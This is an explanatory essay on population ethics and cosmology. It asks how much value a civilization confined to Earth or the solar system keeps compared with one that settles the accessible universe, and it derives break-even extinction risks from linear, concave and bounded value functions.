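# Diminishing returns to resources and the share of cosmic value a restrained civilization keeps

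## The choice between restraint and risk

A civilization that discovers a dangerous technology can ban it for good, or go ahead with it and accept some chance of catastrophe. If people would also need the technology to settle other star systems, the ban gives up more than its everyday uses. A civilization that gives it up, called restrained here, may then stay on Earth, or at most within the solar system, for as long as it lasts. It leaves almost everything it could have reached untouched. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, count 20 billion galaxies in the part of the universe that people starting from Earth could still affect.

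How much value a restrained civilization loses depends on how value grows with resources. If twice the resources always allow twice as much good, the loss is nearly total, and even a very dangerous attempt at expansion could be the better choice. If a rich and happy society on one planet is already close to the best that can happen, restraint loses little, and a modest danger from expansion is enough to justify it.

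### The break-even rule

Give extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. Let f, the share kept, stand for the value of the restrained future on this scale. Going ahead leads to catastrophe with probability p and otherwise to the best feasible future, so its expected value is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p.

Restraint yields f for certain. The two options are equally good when f = 1 − p, and the chance of catastrophe at which this happens is the break-even probability:

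p* = 1 − f.

When the danger exceeds p*, restraint is better. Below p*, going ahead is better.

If f is 0.8, p* is 20%, so the ban is worth having once the chance of catastrophe passes 20%. If f is 0.001, p* is 99.9%. Going ahead is then right even if the chance of catastrophe is 99%, because a 1% chance of the best future is worth ten times as much as the restrained one. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. His figure covers asteroids and stagnation as well as dangerous inventions, so it is only a rough stand-in for p. But with p at 25%, restraint is slightly better if f is 0.8 (0.8 against 0.75), while going ahead is worth 750 times as much as restraint if f is 0.001.

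Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define the numbers on this scale. On their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. A companion post, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, sets the extinction a few hundred years from now, which keeps the deaths of people alive today out of the comparison. Holding that f is 0.8 therefore means being indifferent between the restrained future for certain and an 80% chance of the best future with a 20% chance of extinction. The break-even rule follows almost directly from the definition, and the difficulty is in finding f.

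The share kept, f, also already reflects caution. Someone who would not accept a 20% risk of extinction to get the best future is thereby setting f above 0.8, so adding a further margin for safety would count their caution twice.

The method works only for people who can compare any two prospects and whose rankings satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, which are transitivity, independence (adding the same extra chance to both gambles doesn't change which one is preferred) and continuity. Continuity matters most for bans. Someone who would refuse any chance of extinction, however small, in exchange for any improvement, however large, violates it, so no break-even probability exists for that person.

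### Assumptions

The simple rule makes three assumptions, each of which can be wrong: catastrophe is worth exactly 0, restraint is safe, and going ahead either succeeds completely or fails completely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill assign a value of 0 to extinction, which they define as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor. A war whose survivors rebuild would be worth more than 0, so that possibility raises p*. A lasting tyranny full of suffering could be worth less than 0, which lowers p*.

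A ban keeps a civilization safe only if it holds forever. Bostrom thought it extremely difficult to enforce a ban completely in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. For some of these, such as machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, a single breach could cause extinction. If an imperfect ban leaves a chance r of extinction, restraint is worth only (1 − r) × f. A stricter ban reduces r, but enforcing it may make life worse and so reduce f.

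*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, contains an example of that exchange. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all later times. If a future with neither extinction nor such a government has a value of 1, then f is 0.95 and the break-even probability of extinction is 5%. Since the actual probability is only 1%, the government is the worse option, with an expected value of 0.95 against 0.99 without it.

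Assuming full success overstates the value of going ahead. A civilization could fill the accessible universe and still waste most of it, for instance by treating digital minds badly or by letting whoever arrives first take the distant stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how easily this happens with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their results correspond to five factors, with a future at the 99.9th percentile scoring about 0.48 and the average future about 0.03, roughly a sixteenth as much. If surviving civilizations averaged a sixteenth of the best, going ahead would be worth at most a sixteenth, and restraint with f at 0.8 would win even if there were no danger at all. However, that comparison overstates the case for restraint, since a small civilization can make many of the same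 mistakes about animals or about what makes a life good. Errors common to both futures largely cancel out, so only those peculiar to expansion favor the ban.

### From resources to value

Matter and energy produce moral value in three steps. They support lives, they raise the welfare of each life, and those lives add up in some way to the value of the whole. Returns can diminish at any of these steps, and much confusion comes from assuming that diminishing returns at one step carry over to another.

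A thousand dollars improves a poor person's welfare far more than a rich person's. This does not imply that a civilization with a billion times our resources would be only slightly better than ours, because it could use the extra resources to support more people instead of making each person richer.

Total welfare can grow in proportion to resources, however sharply each person's own returns diminish, if the population grows too. Suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their resources, a common way to model diminishing returns, and one unit of resources is the amount at which life is barely neutral. Ten billion people with 2.7 units each then have a welfare of about 1 apiece, or ten billion in total. If resources grow a thousandfold and the population stays the same, each person's welfare rises to about 7.9, and the total grows roughly eightfold. If the population instead grows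 a thousandfold at the old standard of living, the total also grows a thousandfold. The logarithm determines the best standard of living, which is 2.7 units (more exactly, the number e) because that amount yields the most welfare per unit of resources.

This depends on two further claims. The first is that more resources can support proportionally more lives. This may fail within a single planet or solar system, since people use the best places first, but a second star system like our own should support about as many lives as ours does. The second is that an additional happy life adds as much value as the ones before it. Anyone who denies this, say because they care only about average welfare, has to accept that value grows logarithmically with resources. If extra people add nothing, extra resources can only make people richer, and value levels off as their welfare does. The dispute over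 cosmic resources is therefore mainly about how lives add up. The total view holds that a population is better exactly when its summed wellbeing is greater. On this view, a small population of very well-off people misses out on almost all the value it could have had.

People may find this hard to accept partly because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, making society bigger need not make existing people better off, so its smallness could be a moral failing that nobody notices.

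*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the hypothesis that people have quasilinear utility: the satisfaction they get from spending on themselves levels off, while the satisfaction from spending on moral causes grows in proportion to the money, or nearly so. Someone like this would have no personal use for a second galaxy but could still want one for the good it would do, so a person's own satiation is weak evidence about whether moral value levels off. The paper also observes that self-interested wants are not always modest. A person might want to live as long as possible, or collect star systems as others collect stamps. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive may stop wanting more after succeeding, but when many people have this wish, their combined demand has no limit.

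### Linear, concave, bounded and satiable value

Four terms describe the possible relations between resources and value. Each corresponds to a curve with resources on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis.

- Value is linear when it grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. The sketch is a straight line from the origin: a second flourishing star system adds exactly as much as the first. The share of value kept then equals the share of resources kept, as long as people use them equally well.
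- Value is concave when each further unit of resources still adds something, but less than the unit before. An example is the square root curve, which always rises and grows ever flatter. Four times the resources give twice the value, and a hundred times the resources give ten times the value.
- Value is bounded when it has an upper limit that no amount of resources can exceed. Draw a horizontal ceiling and a curve that climbs towards it without touching it, such as R/(R + k), where R is the amount of resources. This curve reaches half the ceiling when R equals k, the half-saturation point, and nine tenths when R equals 9k.
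- Values are satiable when a modest amount of resources nearly fulfils them. The sketch rises steeply at the left edge and is almost flat after that, like the wants of a person who asks for good health, a few friends and a garden. Insatiable values always gain substantially from more.

Concavity and boundedness overlap but are not equivalent. The square root curve is concave but has no ceiling, and under it a civilization that kept a millionth of the resources would keep only a thousandth of the value. A bounded curve that reaches half its limit at a billion galaxies can be almost straight at the scale of one solar system. Boundedness therefore helps the case for restraint only if value comes near its limit at a scale that a restrained civilization can reach.

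Moorhouse and MacAskill test such a low limit with a future they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy. They live on Earth or beyond it as they choose and may do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science continues without endangering the world, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. This future gets an illustrative value of 0.8 on bounded theories and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. A strictly linear calculation would give a far lower value, since even an ideal society spread over the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

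Common sense favours the higher figure. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, no possible future seems good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. This judgement is hard to resist, but it implies only that f is greater than 0.001. That rules out the strictly linear figure but leaves open whether f is 0.01 or 0.9, and a civilization with f at 0.01 should still gamble at a 98% risk of extinction. Common-sense utopia is also a generous picture of restraint, because its people keep making scientific and technological progress, some of which a permanent ban might forbid. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not trust the intuition themselves, and they use the example to argue that most plausible moral theories make a near-best future much harder to reach.

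### Origins of the question

The modern debate about permanent bans owes much to Bill Joy, a cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, caused a stir in high-tech circles, according to Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us--Revisited* (2015). Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" (quoted in a report on the site of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, IATP). He cited the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

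Joy's critics replied that relinquishment was not feasible. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the developments were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic. These objections don't address what would be lost if a ban succeeded. The loss could be large, because self-replicating machines, one of the things Joy feared, are also a standard proposal for settling other star systems.

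In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that advanced technology could use the resources of the accessible universe to sustain a very large population of happy people, so every year of delay in developing it means the loss of lives worth living. He concluded that standard utilitarians should still prioritize safety over speed, because a delay forfeits only a little of the future, while a catastrophe forfeits all of it. By safety he meant the probability that colonization eventually happens. The argument therefore supports a temporary ban on expansion that makes later expansion safer, but it counts against a permanent ban, which would rule out the colonization that safety is meant to protect. Writers now often use "astronomical waste" for failed rather than delayed expansion, according to the topic page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

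Bostrom goes further and counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of his categories, the "crunch", covers futures where human life continues but never develops into a posthuman civilization of greatly enhanced beings. His examples include a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance to halt progress for good. He acknowledged that a failure to develop technological civilization counts as an existential disaster because of how he had defined the term. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, he kept the idea but called it permanent stagnation, and he defined the loss as the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development".

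That definition cannot settle whether a ban is justified, because confinement destroys most of the desirable potential only if most of what is desirable needs a large scale. If f is 0.001, a restrained civilization has lost nearly as much as an extinct one, and "catastrophe" is a fair word. But a civilization with an f of 0.8 has kept most of what mattered, and the word would group a happy society of billions with a dead planet. Calling confinement a catastrophe already assumes that scale matters a great deal, so the label cannot be evidence that f is small.

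## How much matter and energy a confined civilization has

Astronomers can estimate how much matter and energy a civilization would give up by banning expansion, without deciding what those resources are worth. The estimate compares how much the civilization could reach by expanding with how much it has at home.

### The edge of the accessible universe

The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today can reach only some of the galaxies we observe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that, even with unlimited time, this light will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord estimates the number of galaxies within that distance by multiplying the volume by the density of galaxies, about 0.0009 in every cube a million light years on a side. The result is around 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density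 is uncertain. These galaxies make up less than 5% of those we can now observe. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives a similar figure, 6%.

The figure of 20 billion galaxies assumes travel at the speed of light. A spacecraft that keeps up a constant fraction of that speed covers the same fraction of the distance, so the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of that fraction. At 10% of light speed, it can reach a thousandth of the galaxies, or about 20 million. At less than about 0.2%, a craft starting from Earth cannot escape the Milky Way's gravity without special tricks.

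Constant speed is a demanding assumption, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume that a fixed launcher fires each probe, which then coasts until it brakes at its destination. They count 116 million reachable galaxies for probes launched at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. Ord's method gives about 2.5 billion galaxies at 50% of light speed, about twenty times as many. Most of the difference comes from coasting, which roughly halves the distance a probe can reach and so cuts the reachable volume about eightfold. The rest comes mainly from Armstrong and Sandberg counting only bright galaxies.

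So 20 billion is a ceiling, and the number of galaxies a real civilization could settle may be a hundred times smaller.

The ceiling also depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion. In the standard model, its density stays constant as space grows, which requires the ratio of its pressure to its density to be exactly −1. Measurements put the ratio within about 10% of that. Any value from −1 up to −1/3 leaves a finite number of galaxies in reach. Above −1/3, the number would be unlimited, although Ord doubts that this would provide infinite resources, since most matter may decay before anyone reaches it. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, ending every civilization, whether confined or not.

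Other civilizations could have claimed some of the galaxies, a possibility Ord sets aside in his resource estimates. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that travellers who set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.6 million galaxies. We see no sign that anyone has, which is some evidence that our surroundings are empty, though Armstrong and Sandberg leave the explanation open.

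### The energy budgets of Earth, Sun and galaxy

Power, the energy available per second, is the easiest resource to compare across scales. Ord defines a planet's power as the sunlight it intercepts, a solar system's as the output of its star, and a galaxy's as the light of all its stars. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts.

| Case | Power available (watts) | Number of stars | Fraction of the accessible universe's power |
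|---|---|---|---|
| Earth at roughly present technology | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1, at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its output | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Earth using all its sunlight | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its output | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The whole solar system | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| *Accessible universe, for comparison* | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 10²¹ to 10²³ | 1 |

A civilization that captured all the Sun's power would have over thirty trillion times the power we have today, but only 10⁻²⁰ of what lies within reach. If real spacecraft could reach only a hundredth of the galaxies, the fraction would rise to 10⁻¹⁸.

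Measured by starlight, a society spread over the whole Milky Way would have about a billionth of the total. That is more than the one 20-billionth that Moorhouse and MacAskill get by counting all galaxies as equal, because galaxies vary enormously in size and ours is far brighter than average.

The number of stars is less certain than the number of galaxies. Ord gives a range from 10²¹ to 10²³, but two checks favor the low end. By Ord's accounting, the accessible universe contains about 3 × 10⁵² kilograms of matter, of which at most 2% is in stars. At half the Sun's mass per star, that makes roughly 6 × 10²⁰ stars. The power figures give a similar number, because the accessible universe has the luminosity of 10²⁰ Suns and the Milky Way's stars average about 0.4 of the Sun's output. The natural working figure of 10²², the middle of Ord's range in powers of ten, is therefore probably at least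 ten times too high. Correcting it raises a single-star civilization's share of the stars from 10⁻²² to 10⁻²¹.

Starlight also understates what a civilization could use. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7%, so harnessing this would yield over fifty times as much energy from each kilogram. The solar system has no known black hole. Most of the universe's matter is outside the stars, as dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. If people learned to exploit these sources, the total within reach would grow far more than the solar system's own supply, and a confined civilization's share would shrink further.

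### Using the whole Sun

A ban may also keep a restrained civilization from using all of the solar system's matter and energy. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to capture most of the Sun's light with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors in orbit around it. Machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet and launch the material as new collectors, which beam back energy. The added energy speeds up the mining, so the machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years.

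The plan relies on complete automation, including machines that build more machines. Joy wanted to relinquish these technologies, among others. A civilization that banned them might have to build its collectors slowly by other means, or stay close to the first two rows of the table.

A civilization that did build the swarm would need little of its energy to leave. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send two fusion-braked probes to every galaxy reachable at 80% of light speed, each carrying a 30-gram machine able to copy itself on arrival. With a 500-ton machine instead, the launches would take 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still brief for a civilization that lasts millions of years. At this level of technology, a shortage of energy would not keep people at home, so the ban alone would have to stop anyone able to divert a small part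 of the supply, century after century.

### From energy to lives

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, converts budgets like these into numbers of people. For Earth, he starts with the United Nations projection of about 11 billion people in 2100, assumes the population stays at that level, and counts 11 billion lives per century. He extends this over a million years, a cautious guess at how long our species would last, based on the lifespans of other mammal species and the frequency of natural disasters. This gives at least 100 trillion future lives, a thousand times as many as have been lived so far.

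In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom estimates 10¹⁶ lives for Earth, about a hundred times as many. He assumes a population of only a billion, lasting a billion years, which is roughly how long the planet stays habitable. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. If a restrained civilization's ban really removes the dangers of technology, a billion years is a better assumption for how long it lasts than a million. Supervolcanoes and asteroids would remain, though, and everyone would still live on one planet.

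For the solar system, Newberry scales the population with the power supply. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as Earth intercepts, which would support some 20 quintillion people (2 × 10¹⁹). He assumes that this civilization lasts between a million years and the five billion years left in the Sun's main lifetime, with every length equally likely, for an average of about 2.5 billion years. That makes roughly 10²⁷ lives, trillions of times as many as on Earth. The extra power accounts for a factor of two billion, and the civilization's longer duration for a factor of 2,500.

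In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that settled stars could support at least 10³⁵ human lives. He assumed that probes could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, depending on their speed, and that one star in ten has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. Newberry's estimate for the solar system is hundreds of billions of times as many lives as Bostrom's average per star, because Newberry assumes as many people as the solar system's energy can support, while Bostrom puts people only on the surfaces of suitable planets.

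Simulated minds change the total most. If computers can run human-like minds, and if such minds count morally as people do, Bostrom's lower bound rises from 10³⁵ lives to 10⁵⁸. He estimates that computers powered by the reachable stars could perform 10⁸⁵ operations, or about 10²⁷ for each simulated life. Dividing 10⁵⁸ lives among 10²⁰ stars gives 10³⁸ per star, so the Sun alone could support a thousand times more simulated lives than the biological lives he gives for all the reachable stars together.

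The size of these jumps varies widely. Uncertainty about the number of stars changes the estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred, and travel at a tenth of light speed lowers it by a factor of a thousand. How densely people settle each star changes it by a factor of hundreds of billions, and simulated minds raise it by 23 powers of ten.

A civilization might gain still more by waiting, because the universe is cooling and the least energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the computer's temperature. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could perform a trillion times as much computation. He treats this as an upper bound, because hardware may not work reliably in such cold, and Charles Bennett and colleagues have questioned the argument. A solar-system civilization would also have to store energy for a hundred times longer than the Sun will shine.

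The comparison between restraint and expansion depends on whether an assumption applies to both. If people can run simulated minds whether they stay or go, the extra lives multiply both totals and the solar system's share stays near 10⁻²⁰. If the ban also forbids simulated minds and keeps everyone on Earth, the restrained civilization has 10¹⁶ lives against a possible 10⁵⁸, a share of 10⁻⁴². Estimates of the number of future lives are therefore poor guides to how much a ban would give up unless they come with a list of what the ban forbids.

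They also fix only the share of resources kept. The share of value still depends on how lives add up.

### The cost of waiting

Astronomy puts numbers on Bostrom's point that a delay forfeits only a little of the future. The edge of the accessible universe moves inward by about one light year each year, and about three galaxies pass out of reach. The annual loss is huge in absolute terms (Freethink puts it at about 160 billion stars) but amounts to only one part in five billion of the whole. Ord gives the losses for longer delays:

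- a million years costs about 0.02% of the galaxies;
- a hundred million years costs about 2%;
- a billion years costs about 20%;
- ten billion years costs about 80%.

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the cluster around the Milky Way that is held together by gravity, would remain within reach. The percentages are nearly the same at any travel speed between 2% and 100% of light speed, so uncertainty about how fast future spacecraft will be hardly affects them.

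Delay also lets starlight go unused. The lost light is a tiny part of the energy supply if later people can extract energy from matter itself, but it matters more if they have to rely on starlight.

Ord (2020) argued in *The precipice*, his book on existential risk, that the relative loss is what matters. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of eventual success by more than one part in five billion, and a thousand-year ban needs an improvement of only one part in five million. This calculation treats every galaxy as equally valuable, so anyone who thinks value levels off with scale has even less reason to hurry.

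Suppose, though, that a temporary ban has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, perhaps because the institutions that enforce it keep going after the reason for it has passed. The expected loss is about 1% of the accessible universe, the same as from a guaranteed delay of 50 million years.

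## From a share of resources to a break-even probability

A civilization confined to one star system out of 10²² keeps 10⁻²² of the resources. Its share of the value, f, depends on the formula that turns resources into value. Reasonable-looking formulas give values of f from almost 0 to almost 1, so the break-even probability of catastrophe ranges from nearly 100% down to 1%.

Let x be the number of star systems that a civilization puts to good use, and V(x) the value it gets from them. The share kept is then f = V(1)/V(10²²), and the simple rule gives p* = 1 − f. Assume for now that the ban is perfectly safe, that a successful expansion reaches every star system, and that people use each system equally well in both futures. The star counts suggested that 10²² is probably ten times too high, but using 10²¹ instead leaves the results for bounded value unchanged and moves the logarithmic one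 only from 0.30 to 0.31.

### Four value functions

Linear value needs no parameter: V(x) = x.

Power functions have the form V(x) = xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1. Each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by 10ᵃ, which is about 3.2 when a is 0.5, 1.26 when a is 0.1 and 1.02 when a is 0.01.

The logarithmic function is V(x) = ln(1 + x/x₀). Value is close to linear when resources are well below x₀, and each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of value when they are well above it. A natural choice for x₀ is the sunlight that reaches Earth, about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. The "1 +" gives a civilization with no resources a value of 0. With a plain logarithm, extinction would have a value of minus infinity, and no risk of it would be acceptable.

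The bounded function is V(x) = x/(x + k), where k is the half-saturation point, now measured in star systems. As long as k is far below 10²², a successful expansion brings V very close to its upper limit of 1, so f is about 1/(1 + k) and p* is about k/(1 + k).

The values of f and p* in the table are calculated from these formulas, not taken from published estimates. The last column gives f for a civilization that has only the sunlight falling on Earth.

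| Value function | Parameter | f with the whole solar system (calculated) | p* (calculated) | f with Earth alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 10⁻²² | 1 − 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻³² |
| Power | a = 0.5 | 10⁻¹¹ | 1 − 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Power | a = 0.1 | 0.006 | 99.4% | 0.0007 |
| Power | a = 0.01 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic | x₀ = sunlight reaching Earth | 0.30 | 70% | 0.01 |
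| Bounded | k = 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Bounded | k = 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Bounded | k = 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

### Why diminishing returns are not enough

Every function in the table except the linear one has diminishing returns, yet several still leave the confined civilization with almost none of the value. Under the square root (a = 0.5), it keeps a hundred-billionth, so going ahead would be right even at a 99.99% risk of extinction.

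Going from one star system to 10²² of them takes 22 tenfold steps, and small gains compound over that many. If each step raised value by only 5%, the total would nearly triple, and f would be 0.34. For the confined civilization to keep half the value, a must be below about 0.014, which means that doubling all resources makes the world less than 1% better. Concavity alone is therefore not enough for the civilization to keep a large share of the value, because value must also come close to its maximum with the resources of a single star system.

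An upper limit doesn't guarantee this either. If k is a million star systems, f is a millionth, and if k is 10²², f is 2 × 10⁻²², only twice the linear figure. Whether k is small enough also depends on where the civilization is confined. If k is 0.01, a civilization that uses the whole Sun keeps 0.99 of the value, while one that lives on Earth's sunlight keeps a twenty-millionth.

The logarithm gives a value as high as 0.30 mainly because x₀ is so small. If x₀ were the Sun's whole output, f would fall to 0.014. If it were 20 watts, roughly the power of one human brain, f would rise only to 0.53. Reaching the 0.8 that Moorhouse and MacAskill assign to Common-sense utopia on bounded theories would take an x₀ of about 10⁻⁶¹ watts, which corresponds to nothing anyone could care about. A logarithm therefore cannot easily explain an f of about 0.8.

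A logarithm also makes f depend on the size of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. With 10¹³ star systems instead of 10²², the logarithmic f would be 0.42 and p* 58%, so the discovery would have raised the acceptable risk of extinction by 12 percentage points. Under the bounded function with k at 1 or below, the discovery would have changed neither f nor p*.

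A commenter on Forethought's newsletter asks what could justify a hard ceiling when a logarithm also has diminishing returns. One answer is that any unbounded function leads to fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of a large enough good over any guaranteed good. The Lifespan Dilemma, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky built on an argument by Wei Dai, illustrates the problem. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes a choice between probably living for an extremely long time and near-certain death with a tiny chance of living unimaginably longer. Many small trades lead from the first option to the second. Suppose value is the logarithm of years lived, and each trade lowers the chance of survival by 1% of its current level and squares the number of years. Squaring doubles the logarithm, so each trade nearly doubles expected value. After a thousand trades,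 the chance of survival is about 1 in 23,000. Yudkowsky wrote in his original post, *The Lifespan Dilemma*, that he found the conclusion hard to accept even as a consequentialist.

This chain ends at the 10²² star systems in the accessible universe, because nobody can offer more. So for the choice between restraint and expansion, how much a function rises between one star system and all of them matters more than whether it has a ceiling. The ceiling matters to anyone who thinks the available resources might turn out to be far larger. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays that include *No Easy Eutopia*, sets unbounded concave views aside because they share the fanaticism of linear views and most of the problems of bounded ones. One of those problems is that they violate separability, the principle that the value of what we do doesn't depend on lives we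 cannot affect.

A low ceiling has its own drawback, which is extreme risk aversion. If k is 0.01, a civilization certain to keep one star system should refuse a 99% chance of the entire accessible universe if the remaining 1% is extinction. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a view timid if it permits passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a small added risk, and argue that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion.

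*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) finds a similar dependence on curvature when it asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the faster economic growth that AI might bring. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be acceptable in its models. If a standard measure of risk aversion is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit and the acceptable risk is much smaller. The smallest acceptable risk is about 2%, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*. That figure assumes that growth rises from 2% to 10% a year and that AI does not lengthen lives.

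These figures do not carry over to the cosmic case, because Jones considers people who grow richer, while an expanding civilization can also add people. On the total view, f is then 10⁻²² again, no matter how sharply each person's returns diminish.

However, even strict total utilitarians might not face linear returns in practice. MacAskill suggests they could pursue unusual goals, such as maximizing the chance of producing infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less. They might also bargain with whoever is simulating our world, if anyone is, starting with the most likely candidates. If one star system were enough for the best attempts, a civilization confined to one would lose little. But MacAskill leaves these ideas for further study, and the confined civilization would still need to devote itself to a very specific and peculiar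 project.

### Value at each moment and value over all time

Counting star systems leaves out how long a civilization lasts. In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney distinguishes two reasons the far future could matter so much: humanity could last a very long time, and it could spread over a very large region. He estimates that even if people never leave Earth, they could survive for some 500 million years before the Sun makes it too hot.

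An upper limit on value can apply to each moment or to the whole of history. If it applies to each moment, a century of a flourishing solar system may be nearly as good as a century of a flourishing universe, but two such centuries are twice as good as one. The share kept, f, is then roughly the share at each moment multiplied by the ratio of the confined civilization's lifetime to the expanding one's. Suppose the confined civilization lasts for the Sun's remaining five billion years and the expanding one for 500 billion. With k at 0.01, the share at each moment is 0.99, but f is about 0.01 and p* is 99%. If both civilizations lasted equally long, f would be 0.99.

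Saving energy widens the gap. If a civilization could store energy indefinitely without loss, a total supply E used at a rate x would last E/x years, and each year would be worth x/(x + k). The total value would be E/(x + k), so for any fixed rate of use, value is proportional to E. Adding moments avoids diminishing returns in the same way that adding people does, and f falls back to 10⁻²². How far a real civilization could extend its life this way depends on how long it could store energy, which nobody knows. Someone who believes value is limited at each moment should therefore ask how confinement affects a civilization's lifespan before asking how much space it needs.

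If the limit applies to the whole of history, a civilization that lasts long enough on one planet may come close to it. Value can then be modeled as L/(L + K), where L is the number of lives ever lived, replacing the number of star systems, and K is the number of lives at which history reaches half its possible value. If K is a trillion, the 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom estimates for Earth would reach 99.99% of the limit, so a civilization confined to Earth would lose almost nothing.

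But a limit over all time makes the case for a ban weaken as the years pass. If S lives have already been lived and a confined civilization will have T lives in total, then restraint can still add V(T) − V(S), and successful expansion can add up to 1 − V(S). Dividing the two gives

f = (T − S)/(T + K), and so p* = (S + K)/(T + K).

About a hundred billion people have lived so far, so with K at a trillion and T at 10¹⁶, p* is now about 0.01%. It will reach 50% when half of the 10¹⁶ people have lived, and approach 100% near the end, because people who are about to die out anyway have little to lose by gambling. A limit at each moment has a similar effect, because the confined civilization runs out of time first. A ban that is right today may be wrong in half a billion years, so a permanent ban is harder to defend than a very long one.

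### The window for an upper limit

If value is bounded, confinement loses little only when the limit falls within a fairly small range, according to *Beyond Existential Risk*. The limit has to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to come close to it, but high enough that humanity isn't close to it already. If humanity were already close, the survival of civilization would add little value, and the main argument for giving the long-term future priority would fail.

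In the formula for a limit over all time, this range runs from a K of 9 × 10¹¹ to about a ninth of the confined civilization's total lives. If K is any lower, the lives lived so far account for more than a tenth of the limit. If K is any higher, confinement keeps less than nine tenths of what is still to be gained.

- If Earth has 10¹⁴ lives in all, as Newberry estimates, K must lie between about 10¹² and 10¹³.
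- If it has 10¹⁶ lives, K may be as high as 10¹⁵.
- If the civilization uses the whole solar system and has 10²⁷ lives, K may be as high as 10²⁶.

A moral theory would need a special reason to put the limit on value between 10¹² and 10¹³ lives. The range for a solar system spans fourteen powers of ten, so a theory's limit could fall within it without any special tuning. Someone who thinks value is bounded but has no idea where the limit lies should find a ban on leaving the solar system much easier to accept than a ban on leaving Earth.

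Raising the limit to escape such difficulties makes value behave more as if it were linear, as MacAskill points out in a footnote on how bounded views handle harms. A bounded view with a high limit also stops matching the intuition about Common-sense utopia, which was the reason for believing in a low limit.

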